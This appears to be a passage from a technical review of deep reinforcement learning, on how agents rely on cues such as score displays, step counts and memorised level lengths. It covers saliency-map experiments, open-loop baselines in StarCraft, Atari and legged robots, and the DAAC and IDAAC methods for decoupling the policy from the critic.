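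The formula for saliency helps explain the mismatch. It measures how much the network's output changes when a region is blurred, and that change can be equally large whether the region shows the true score or a false one. It doesn't measure whether the resulting action is good.

### Hint pixels

In Amidar, the agent's results changed while its saliency maps stayed the same. Greydanus and colleagues instead trained agents whose play looked the same but whose maps differed. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames, with the brightest marking the action that a strong expert agent would most likely choose. One group of agents learned to copy the expert from these frames, while a control group learned from frames with random hints.

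After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In all three games, saliency maps clearly showed the agents with true hints focusing on the hint pixels, while the control agents had to use the game itself.

They also showed 31 students videos of an agent that relied on hints and a control agent playing Breakout, and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 48.4% chose the hint agent and 35.5% the control. With saliency maps added, 25.8% chose the hint agent and 58.1% the control.

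Watching the agents did not expose the difference because the hints were always present and correct. Scrambling the hints mid-game would probably have exposed it quickly, as altering the score did in Amidar. The two experiments therefore suggest using saliency maps to find a display the agent might depend on, then changing that display to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Researchers have seldom followed up saliency maps with experiments. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that 11 papers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. One of the untested claims came from Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), who noted that the second screen of bricks in Breakout differs from the first only in the accumulated score, so an agent that overfits to the score might struggle there. They suggested training an agent without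 the score pixels, which is essentially what Song and colleagues later did in Sonic.

Blurring a score to make a saliency map creates a frame that the game could never produce, so the network's response may not reflect normal play. People can also easily make up explanations for what the maps show. In Breakout, the maps often highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, which people took as evidence that agents aim for such gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other, so it depended on where the gap was.

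Recent work also alters the game without retraining the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) trains agents on standard Atari games and tests them on variants for 30 episodes each, with three random seeds. Most variants simplify the game or change something that shouldn't matter, such as colours, so an agent that has learned the task should do at least as well as before. These tests measure reliance on superficial cues in general and provide little evidence about counters.

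### Hiding the display

Covering the display is the simplest remedy, and its success depends on what else changes between training and deployment. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) tested the ideal case in a small maze, where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door in one of three positions. During training, the colour of the key and door revealed the door's position. In the test mazes, both were always grey. All agents did nearly perfectly in training. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss, an agent that saw everything lost 0.91 in the test mazes, while an agent that couldn't see colours lost nothing. Hiding the cue eliminated the loss because the colour was the only thing that changed, whereas new Sonic levels differ in much more than the meaning of the timer.

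Hüyük and colleagues also show how to find which part of such an agent fails. They keep the part of the network that extracts features from the image and retrain only the part that chooses actions, using the test mazes. For the agent that saw everything, this recovered 0.65 of the 0.91 it had lost. Its features still contained most of what it needed, but it had learned the wrong response to them. A third agent, which couldn't see where the door was and could rely only on colour, lost 0.84. Retraining recovered only 0.23 of that, because its features held little of use. An agent trained only on a scoreboard would have the same problem.

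Masks can also remove useful information. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used masks based on what human players attend to in six Atari games. Agents with these masks scored 10% higher on average than an unmasked agent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant across all games. Agents with inverted masks scored 32% lower than the unmasked agent.

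Learning from recordings is harder if the recorded player could see something hidden from the learner. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) recorded a strong agent playing Pong and trained others on the recordings with the opponent and the score covered. The strong agent sent the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better than they were to a learner that couldn't see the opponent. Hiding the clock could mislead a learner in the same way. If a recorded racing driver takes risky bends only in the last seconds, when a crash loses little reward, a learner without the clock will underestimate the danger of taking them earlier.

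None of the standard learners in the Pong test found an effective policy, including one that played the masked game directly instead of learning from recordings. Li and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible reward and the worst next state found by sampling to actions the recorded player didn't take. It outperformed the standard algorithm on all twelve Atari games in which the player and the learner saw different things. But like the Sonic experiment, the Pong test doesn't isolate the effect of the counter, because the mask covered both the opponent and the score.

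### Randomising the display and adding levels

A trainer can also leave the display in place but randomize what it shows. The closest test of this is the hint-pixel experiment, whose control agents saw random hints throughout training and learned to play from the rest of the screen without falling below human level. The equivalent for a timer is a random reading at every step. Randomizing only the starting value is weaker, because an agent with memory can subtract the first reading from the current one to get the elapsed time. Such an agent can also count steps itself, even if the display is masked or random.

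Training on more levels should make a counter less useful, because the same reading then calls for more and more conflicting actions. It may take many levels, since 47 didn't stop the Sonic agent from reaching 5,000 with the scoreboard alone. Song and colleagues found that the number of levels an agent can memorise depends on its network. In a simulated control task where agents saw only level-specific features, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise two but not five, and a larger version couldn't memorise even two. On CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, they trained a range of larger image networks on 100 levels. Nearly all reached the maximum training score of 10, but none scored above 6.5 on new levels.

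Longer training doesn't make up for having too few training levels. When Nichol and colleagues trained one policy on all 47 Sonic levels, its test results stopped improving after about 50 million steps, even though its training results kept improving.

During training, Bertoin and Rachelson's method randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the network's last layer of image features, instead of altering the image, so that the network can't depend on exact locations. With this method, a network trained on one collection of handwritten digits recognised 91.2% of the digits in another, compared with 81.6% without it. In Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, agents trained this way generalised better than agents trained with other forms of regularisation. The method suits backgrounds better than counters, because the swaps move features slightly without deleting them, so a network may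 still be able to read a timer whose digits have shifted.

Before removing a display, the trainer also has to decide whether the agent should be reading it. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and a bar at the bottom of the screen shows how much is left. In one of the claims collected by Atrey and colleagues, Nikulin and colleagues (2019) describe an agent that attends to the bar when oxygen runs low and then surfaces to refill. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2018) found that an agent that hadn't learned what the bar meant died mostly of suffocation. The oxygen deadline is part of the game, so if the trainer masked the bar, the agent would have to keep track of its oxygen some other way.

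## Policies that act on the step count alone

An agent that counts its own steps can act on elapsed time even when the timer is hidden. An *open-loop policy* chooses actions from the step count alone, while a *closed-loop policy* chooses them from what it observes. In a game that always starts and responds the same way, an open-loop policy can score as well as a closed-loop one. Two of the most popular benchmarks in reinforcement learning have had this weakness. Walking robots also use timing, but with better reason, because walking is a repeating motion.

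### When a list of actions is enough

Suppose every episode starts in the same state $s_0$, and the current state and action fully determine the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. An optimal deterministic policy then takes the same sequence of actions, $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}$, in every episode. An agent that knows this sequence can follow it using only the step count, visiting the same states and earning the same reward without observing the state. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) point out in *SMACv2* that the same holds for a team of agents, where each needs only the step count and its own identity.

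The list of actions covers only the states along one path. If the starting state varies, even the first action may be wrong. If the outcome of an action varies, the agent can leave the path and reach a state the list does not cover.

Suppose an agent must walk ten cells along a corridor and then step left through a side door. Stepping left anywhere else drops it into a ditch and ends the episode with no reward. If every move works, the list "forward ten times, then left" always succeeds. Now suppose each forward move has a 10% chance of slipping, which leaves the agent where it was. The list has no extra moves to make up for a slip, so it succeeds only if none of the ten forward moves slips, which has a probability of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$.

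The best possible list allows for one slip by including eleven forward moves. It succeeds when exactly one of them fails:

$$11 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{10} = 0.384$$

An agent that can see its cell walks until it is level with the door and then steps left. With 20 steps allowed, it fails about four times in a million. If the door is 50 cells away, the best fixed list of moves has 55 forward moves and succeeds 18% of the time, whereas the agent that can see its cell needs only a longer time limit.

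The result depends on the environment as well as the agent. If the corridor ends in a wall level with the door, extra forward moves do nothing, so the agent can't overshoot the door. A list with 15 forward moves then succeeds 99.8% of the time, even though the agent still observes nothing.

### The StarCraft test

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. Each of its 14 scenarios has fixed units and starting positions for both sides. Ellis and colleagues tested how much the agents needed to observe by training open-loop and closed-loop versions of two strong algorithms: MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and QMIX, a form of Q-learning that combines the agents' values into one for the team. The open-loop agents received only their identity and the step number, while the closed-loop agents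 received the usual observations plus the step number.

Ellis and colleagues plot the win rates as learning curves and describe the pattern by scenario. They tried open-loop QMIX only on scenarios that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

| Open-loop result | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| MAPPO won as often as with full observations | `bane_vs_bane`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z`, `2s3z` |
| High win rates, but well behind full observations | `8m_vs_9m`, `27m_vs_30m` |
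| Good results with QMIX | `2c_vs_64zg` (where MAPPO learned nothing), `MMM2` |
| No good policy with either algorithm | `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor`, `6h_vs_8z`, `5m_vs_6m` |

The two sides were equal in the four scenarios in the top row, and the agents were outnumbered in the bottom four. In `corridor`, for instance, six units must block a narrow passage against 24 enemies. A plausible reason is that only an even fight leaves room for a slightly mistimed attack.

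At each step, the open-loop agents still received the game's list of currently available actions, which includes an attack only if the target is within range. An agent could therefore favour attacking a particular enemy and, in effect, hold its fire until that enemy came close, without observing it. Some of the wins may depend on this.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues took trained QMIX agents, blanked out every feature of the game, and trained a new network to predict the agents' value estimates from the timing alone. The error peaked at about 15% of the average value and was between 5% and 10% for most of the episode.

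Their new benchmark, SMACv2, varies the start of every battle. It draws each unit from three types with fixed probabilities, then either scatters the agents' units at random on one side, with the enemy in mirror-image positions, or places them in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. Units also have their true sight and attack ranges, subject to a minimum attack range, instead of the same ranges for all. In training runs of ten million steps, with three random seeds, the open-loop agents learned no good policy on any map, including maps where closed-loop QMIX and MAPPO often won. The open-loop agents still had the list of available actions, so that list isn't enough by itself for learning a good policy. Blanking out all features in SMACv2 raised the error in predicting values by at least 12% of the average value, compared with at most 7% in the original scenarios.

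Random starts don't rule out every memorised plan. An agent could look at the starting position, recall a list of actions that worked from there and follow it without looking again. SMACv2 has too many starting positions for this to be practical, but it could work in a benchmark with only a few.

### Memorised play in Atari games

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on its games, started every game in the same state. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. The Brute builds a tree of the action and screen histories it has encountered. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once after a given history shows what it will always do there. The Brute repeats the best run it has found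 and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

To tell memorised play from skill, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*. At every frame, the game ignores the agent's chosen action with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the last action it executed. They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. A new action therefore starts $k$ frames late with probability

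$$\varsigma^{k}(1-\varsigma)$$

so 75% of actions start on time, 19% start one frame late and 5% start two frames late. (The paper prints this formula with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped, which would make only a quarter of actions start on time.)

The table gives the average scores of the Brute and DQN over the last 100 episodes of 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

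| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score. DQN lost at most 11% and gained slightly on two games. A third agent, with a simpler algorithm and hand-designed features, lost between 1% and 19%. Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, so a ranking based on the deterministic games would have placed the Brute's memorised play above DQN's skill.

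These losses may overstate the harm that late actions do to a fixed list of actions, because Machado and colleagues retrained the Brute under sticky actions instead of replaying the runs it had already found. Its tree stores whole histories, so a single late action can put it in a branch it has never explored, where it must start learning again. A 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which the paper reproduces, is closer to a replay. On 61 games, an agent trained in the deterministic versions did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness, including repeated actions. A version of the agent trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but was more robust when conditions varied.

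Sticky actions do little harm to an agent that responds to the screen, because it can change its action. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off, an agent close to the edge can switch to doing nothing, and the game will probably stop repeating the earlier jump in time. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is riskier, since a random action could push even a careful player off. Starting each game with a random number of idle steps is gentler, but it has no effect in Freeway, and the game is still deterministic after the idle steps. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with these random starts.

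### Gait clocks and motion phase

Walking repeats the same movements, so a controller for a legged robot has good reason to track time. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements such as walking, cartwheels and backflips. The reward depends on how closely the character matches the recording at each moment, so the same posture may earn full reward at one time and little at another. The policy therefore receives a *phase*, a number that rises from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end and resets to 0 if the movement repeats. Without it, the agent would face the state aliasing that a hidden deadline causes.

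The phase does not indicate the remaining time. One running cycle lasts 0.8 seconds and an episode lasts 20 seconds, so the phase repeats 25 times per episode. Training episodes also began at varied points in the recording, so the phase didn't match the number of steps taken.

Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, used a clock without any recording to copy. They trained a policy in simulation for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Each foot alternates between *swing*, when it is in the air, and *stance*, when it is on the ground. At point $\phi$ in the cycle, the reward for one foot is

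$$R(s,\phi) = C_{\text{force}}(\phi)\, q_{\text{force}}(s) + C_{\text{speed}}(\phi)\, q_{\text{speed}}(s)$$

where $q_{\text{force}}$ and $q_{\text{speed}}$ measure the force on the foot and its speed. During swing, $C_{\text{force}}$ is about −1 and $C_{\text{speed}}$ about 0, so the robot loses reward for putting weight on the foot. During stance the two values swap, and it loses reward for moving the foot. If both feet follow the same cycle at the same time, the robot hops. If one is half a cycle behind the other, it walks or runs.

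Because this reward changes with $\phi$, the policy needs to know $\phi$ to predict it. Siekmann and colleagues provide one sine wave per foot:

$$\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi(\phi + \theta_{\text{left}})}{L}\right), \qquad \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi(\phi + \theta_{\text{right}})}{L}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps in a cycle, $\phi$ is the current step within it, and $\theta_{\text{left}}$ and $\theta_{\text{right}}$ shift the feet relative to each other. In walking, one wave is the mirror image of the other, so almost every pair of readings occurs twice per cycle. The network can use its memory to determine whether a wave is rising or falling.

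The policy also receives estimates of the robot's joint positions, joint velocities and pelvis orientation, so it isn't open-loop. To prepare it for the real robot, training varied the ground's friction and slope, the mass and damping of the joints, and the rate at which the policy ran, so a tick of the clock didn't always last the same time. Outdoors, with no view of its surroundings, the robot hopped on and off a sidewalk, walked with one foot on a curb, ran over small bumps and went down five stairs. These were filmed demonstrations without counted trials, so they show that the policy can recover but not how often it does.

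In *Sim-to-Real Learning of Footstep-Constrained Bipedal Dynamic Walking* (2022), the controller assumes that a foot has landed once its clock passes a threshold, and then issues the next footstep target. The real robot therefore doesn't need force sensors to detect landings. But if the foot lands late, for example because it stepped in a hole, the next target still arrives on schedule, and the policy has to correct for the delay using its other observations.

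### Walking without observations

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed observations from the policy altogether. Each joint $i$ follows an oscillation

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\bigl(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\bigr) + b_i$$

where $a_i$ is the size of the swing, $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints, and $b_i$ its centre. The angle $\theta_i$ advances at one speed during swing and another during stance. With no feedback in the formula, a computer can work out every target position before the robot moves. An optimiser chose about a dozen numbers for each task, using only the total reward of each episode.

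On five simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks, with ten runs per task, the oscillators scored about as well as PPO and below soft actor-critic. The environments, including Hopper, are largely deterministic, but the result still surprised Raffin and colleagues because balancing seems to need feedback. Part of the explanation may be that some bodies settle back into a steady rhythm on their own after a small error. The method also has some low-level feedback, since a motor controller corrects each joint's position towards its target, but it has no feedback to correct the robot's overall posture.

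They then disturbed the trained policies in two ways. Noise or a fault in one sensor badly hurt soft actor-critic's performance but had no effect on the oscillators, which don't use sensor readings. A version of soft actor-critic trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it and was less affected, so the sensor was not essential to the task, even though the original policy relied on it heavily. Random pushes of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode, did hurt the oscillators' performance.

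They also transferred policies to a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and legs. The table gives average speeds over ten runs.

| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, sees joint positions and velocities | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Open-loop oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

Soft actor-critic had learned jerky, rapid commands that the real motors couldn't follow. Neither method's training included the kind of variation that Siekmann and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't show that observation is a handicap in general. Soft actor-critic had no clock and still walked faster than the oscillators in simulation, so a gait doesn't need one.

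Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, tested how far a policy can get after it stops observing. They trained agents to prefer predictable sequences of actions by changing the reward to

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\bigl[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log p(a_t \mid a_{t-\tau}, \dots, a_{t-1})\bigr]$$

where $p$ is a model that predicts the next action from the previous $\tau$ actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference. An action costs reward when the policy strongly favours it but the model didn't expect it. In the test, the agent chose its first 15 actions from observations, and the model then generated the rest from the earlier actions alone. In a task where a simulated cheetah runs, an episode has 250 decisions, so 94% of them involved no observation.

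The trained model generally earned the most reward of the sequence generators that Saanum and colleagues compared. A simpler generator, which favours actions that a file-compression program can compress well, came close on the cheetah and on a running two-legged walker, where good solutions are periodic. On a fish-swimming task, random actions beat the trained model until they let the agent observe for its first 25 actions instead of 15. The model doesn't need a step count, because it can continue a rhythm from the earlier actions. But like a fixed list of actions, it can't respond if the body falls out of that rhythm.

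### When the timing is disturbed

A policy with a clock in its input is not open-loop if it still uses observations to correct itself when events no longer match the clock. Peng and colleagues tested this by pushing their characters at the pelvis for 0.2 seconds in mid-movement, raising the force by 10 newtons at a time until the character fell. The running policy withstood 720 newtons forwards and 300 sideways, and the walking policy withstood 240 forwards and 300 sideways. Training had not included pushes. They suspect that the random variation in actions during training taught the characters to recover.

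Their clock still limits recovery because the phase advances at a constant rate. A character that stumbles can't pause the movement until it regains its balance, so it has to catch up with the recording. Peng and colleagues expect that a policy free to adjust the timing would recover more naturally.

An agent can also act from memory for a while and go back to using observations when they return. In *Lights out*, Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to cross mazes in which some areas hide its position. While blind, the agent updates an estimate of its situation after each action and uses that estimate to choose the next one. They report that it coped with longer blind stretches than it had met in training. In the slippery corridor, such an agent would still misjudge its position if it slipped while blind, but it could correct the error at the first visible cell, whereas an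 agent following a fixed list of actions would carry the error to the door.

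## Value estimates that memorise how many steps remain

An agent's behaviour can depend on timing even if it never reads a clock or counts its steps. In a game with many levels, the critic can predict how soon a reward will arrive by recognising the level and recalling how long it takes. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this memorisation harms the policy when the policy and the critic share a network. The remaining steps here are those the agent still needs to reach the goal, which vary by level and don't depend on any time limit.

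### Two levels of Ninja

Ninja is one of the 16 games in Procgen. The player moves right, past bombs and platforms, to a goal that is worth 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns a reward, and the screen shows only part of the level at a time. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels whose opening scenes are equivalent apart from the scenery, which is black in one and blue in the other. The right action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, the opening scenes are worth

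$$10 \times 0.999^{24} = 9.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} = 9.51$$

A critic that uses only the information needed for acting must predict the same value for both scenes. Its best prediction is 9.64, which is off by about 0.125 for each. To remove this error, it has to distinguish the levels, and the background colour is enough for that. The colour doesn't affect the reward, but in a fixed set of training levels it predicts the number of steps left.

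The gap of 0.25 is only about 2.6% of the value, so the critic gains little accuracy by memorising levels that differ only in length. It gains more if they also differ in difficulty. With invented success rates of 95% on the short level and 60% on the long one, the opening scenes would have values of 9.3 and 5.7. PPO averaged 7.3 out of 10 on Ninja's training levels, so failures were common, and the critic may have memorised which levels were hard as well as which were long.

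### From the critic to the policy

Agents that learn from images usually have one large network, the *encoder*, that turns the image into a list of features. Two small *heads* then use these features, one to choose actions and one to predict the value. PPO trains all three parts together to maximise

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = J_\pi - \alpha_1 L_V + \alpha_2 S_\pi$$

where $J_\pi$ rewards actions that turned out better than expected, $L_V$ is the squared error of the value predictions, and $S_\pi$ is a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance.

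Reducing $L_V$ changes the encoder as well as the value head. If the background helps predict value, the encoder learns to represent it, and the policy head receives that information too. The policy head can then learn to associate a certain blue pattern with the jump that worked on that training level. This association earns full reward in training, so nothing discourages it, but on a new level the same pattern may appear where there is nothing to jump over.

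### Evidence that the critic memorises

The discount is so mild that the true value on a 50-step Ninja level rises almost linearly, from 9.51 at the start to 10 at the goal. Raileanu and Fergus plotted the predicted value over an episode. It also rose almost linearly for a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, but not for one trained on 10,000. A network could in principle judge its progress from the screen, but the agent trained on 10,000 levels saw the same kind of screens and its predictions did not rise linearly. The plots for CoinRun, Climber and Jumper look similar, though each shows a single level.

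They also compared predictions for the opening scenes of 200 levels that every agent had trained on. In Ninja, Climber and Jumper, these predictions generally varied less across levels for agents trained on more levels. An agent that can't recognise levels should predict much the same value for every equivalent opening.

Another experiment trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents with a larger value error at the end of training scored higher on new levels. This fits the argument, because on a single environment a more accurate critic usually goes with better performance, not worse. But it doesn't show that accurate values cause poor generalisation, because the number of training levels could explain both the value errors and the scores. More levels are harder to memorise, which raises the value error, and they also give the policy more varied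 practice. Testing the causal claim would require comparing agents that have the same training levels but different value errors.

Raileanu and Fergus tested the link to the policy most directly by changing the backgrounds of 1,000 observations from training levels, with ten new versions of each. The features of PPO agents trained on 200 levels changed more than those of agents trained with their method, but the action probabilities showed no significant difference between methods. They point out that several Procgen actions do the same thing, so a shift in probabilities need not change the behaviour. Action probabilities are therefore a poor measure here, and the link to the policy has no direct support.

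### Separate networks and the advantage

Their remedy first gives the policy and the critic separate networks, with parameters $\theta$ and $\phi$. The critic's memorisation then doesn't matter, because the agent doesn't use the critic after training. But separation alone didn't seem to be enough. In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents with two networks made no progress on many Procgen games. The policy objective gives a sparse and noisy training signal, and the encoder had been learning useful features mostly from the value error.

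Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to predict the advantage as well, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the Ninja example, standing still for one step and then playing on delays the goal by a step. The advantage of standing still is $-0.0098$ on the short level and $-0.0095$ on the long one, so the advantages differ by only a thousandth as much as the levels' values do. Fatal actions are an exception. Walking into a bomb loses the whole value, so its advantage is $-9.76$ on the short level and $-9.51$ on the long one, which differ by the full 0.25.

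The resulting algorithm, *decoupled advantage actor-critic* (DAAC), trains the policy network to maximise

$$J_{\text{DAAC}}(\theta) = J_\pi(\theta) + \alpha_s S_\pi(\theta) - \alpha_a L_A(\theta)$$

The first term is PPO's usual objective,

$$J_\pi(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and $\hat A_t$ is the advantage from generalised advantage estimation. The clipping removes any incentive to push $\rho_t$ far from 1 in a single update. The last term in $J_{\text{DAAC}}$ is the error of the predicted advantage, and the critic has its own loss:

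$$L_A(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\hat A_t - A_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right)^2, \qquad L_V(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\hat V_t - V_\phi(s_t)\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in the batch, and $\hat V_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode. After searching over settings, Raileanu and Fergus passed each batch of experience through the policy network once and through the critic nine times.

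DAAC's critic still showed the near-linear rise after training on 200 levels, as an accurate critic should. The advantage that the policy network predicted had no clear relation to the step number.

### An adversary that guesses the order

The second addition tries to remove information about the remaining steps from the policy's features. If the features reveal how many steps are left, someone who sees the features of two moments in an episode can tell which came first. A small extra network, the *discriminator* $D$, learns to do exactly that. For two observations $s_i$ and $s_j$ with features $f_i$ and $f_j$, its output $D(f_i, f_j)$ is the estimated probability that $s_i$ came first. When $s_i$ did come first, its loss is

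$$L_D(\psi) = -\log D_\psi(f_i, f_j) - \log\left[1 - D_\psi(f_j, f_i)\right]$$

(The paper prints the pair in the same order in both terms. A discriminator would minimise that version by always answering one half, so the order in the second term is presumably a misprint.)

The encoder trains against the discriminator with the loss

$$L_E(\theta) = -\tfrac12 \log D_\psi(f_i, f_j) - \tfrac12 \log\left[1 - D_\psi(f_i, f_j)\right]$$

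This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the discriminator gives a probability of 0.5, and rises to 1.20 at a probability of 0.9. Each loss updates only its own network, and the critic is not involved. The full method, *invariant decoupled advantage actor-critic* (IDAAC), maximises $J_{\text{DAAC}} - \alpha_i L_E$.

The adversary targets the order of moments within an episode, so it can remove only cues that change during the episode, such as scenery that differs from one part of the level to the next. It can't remove a background that stays black throughout a level, which lets the agent recognise that the level is short but not tell which of two moments came first.

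### Scores on new levels

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps and tested them on the full range of levels, with ten runs per method. They report each score as a percentage of PPO's. The strongest earlier method was Cobbe and colleagues' *phasic policy gradient* (PPG), which also has two networks. PPG periodically trains the policy network to predict values too, using a large store of recent experience and a penalty for changing its choice of actions.

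On new levels, PPG scored 152.2, DAAC 162.3 and IDAAC 163.7, with standard deviations of about 6. On the training levels, PPG scored highest, with 144.5 against 131.0 for DAAC and 132.2 for IDAAC, although the paper's text says that DAAC and IDAAC scored higher on both. Their performance dropped less than PPG's between training and new levels.

The adversary therefore added 1.4 points on average, with a standard error of about 2.8. Small gaps like this can easily mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games and found that comparisons based on a handful of runs could rank two methods in the wrong order.

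The paper's table of scores by game gives a somewhat different picture. Dividing each game's average by PPO's and averaging over the 16 games gives about 150% for PPG, 169% for DAAC and 176% for IDAAC. The adversary therefore added 7 percentage points, but 3 of them came from one game, Plunder. On Ninja, the game the paper uses to make its argument, the agents scored 6.8 both with and without the adversary.

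Two ablations, with five runs each, tested the other parts of DAAC. One kept the separate networks but had the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage. It did worse than DAAC on new levels, so a more accurate critic can't explain all of DAAC's gain. The other kept PPO's single network and added an advantage prediction next to the value prediction. It also did worse on new levels, which suggests that training the policy's encoder on the value error hurts generalisation even when the encoder also learns to predict the advantage. DAAC was clearly better than both on most games and about equal on CaveFlyer and Maze.

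Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that hiding the remaining steps won't help with every problem. They expect the largest gains in partially observed tasks where the agent has to reach a goal and episodes vary in length, such as navigating different layouts. If the task has a real deadline, the policy needs to know how much time remains, and the adversary would work against it. They also say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

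### Whether the account has held

Later work supports the claim that a policy and a critic need different features, and the text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a key point about shared networks. The evidence is weaker for the remedies and for the idea that value information itself harms a policy.

In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) reran DAAC and PPG with the same settings for every game, and the two methods' ranking reversed. They say the original DAAC results used different settings for each game, but Raileanu and Fergus's appendix describes the same settings for all games. The table compares test scores from the two papers, each relative to that paper's own PPO runs.

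| Method | Networks | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | shared | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | separate | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | separate | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | separate | 163.7 | not in the comparison |
| Delayed-critic policy gradient | shared | not yet published | 184.5 |
| The same, with prediction of the game's dynamics | shared | not yet published | 202.2 |

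The two best methods are Moon and colleagues' own, and each uses a single network for the policy and the critic. They argue that the critic memorises the few states it has seen recently, so they train it rarely and on much more data. Between these updates, a penalty keeps the critic's predictions close to their earlier values while the policy learns. In a further test, they added a separate critic to estimate the advantages and used the delayed critic only to shape the features. This version still beat PPG, which suggests that value prediction can produce features that generalise well if the training data are varied enough.

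Another of their results is hard to reconcile with memorised level lengths being the main problem. Lowering the critic's discount factor in PPG from 0.999 to 0.995 raised average scores on both training and new levels. On the two Ninja levels, that change would widen the gap in value from 0.25 to 1.08, which would strengthen the critic's incentive to tell them apart. However, the average covers many games with frequent rewards, where a shorter horizon may help for other reasons.

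Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured directly what the features contain. They used *mutual information*, which says how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With separate PPO networks, the policy's features held 20% less information about which level the agent was on than shared features did, and the critic's held 35% more. This is the asymmetry that Raileanu and Fergus described. Garcin and colleagues also prove that the gap between training and general performance is at most

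$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A; L)}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z_A; L)$ is the information that the policy's features $Z_A$ hold about the level, and no value exceeds $D/2$ in size. For Ninja, with 200 levels and values up to 10, features that identified every level would allow a gap of up to 4.6 points. PPO's actual gap was 1.4, so the bound says only that recognising levels makes poor generalisation possible.

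Other findings in the same paper fit the original account less well:

- Separate networks without any value or advantage prediction improved PPO on both training and new levels, and beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. This conflicts with Cobbe and colleagues' result. The separated agents reused each batch once for the policy and nine times for the critic, the same numbers as DAAC, and that may be part of the reason.
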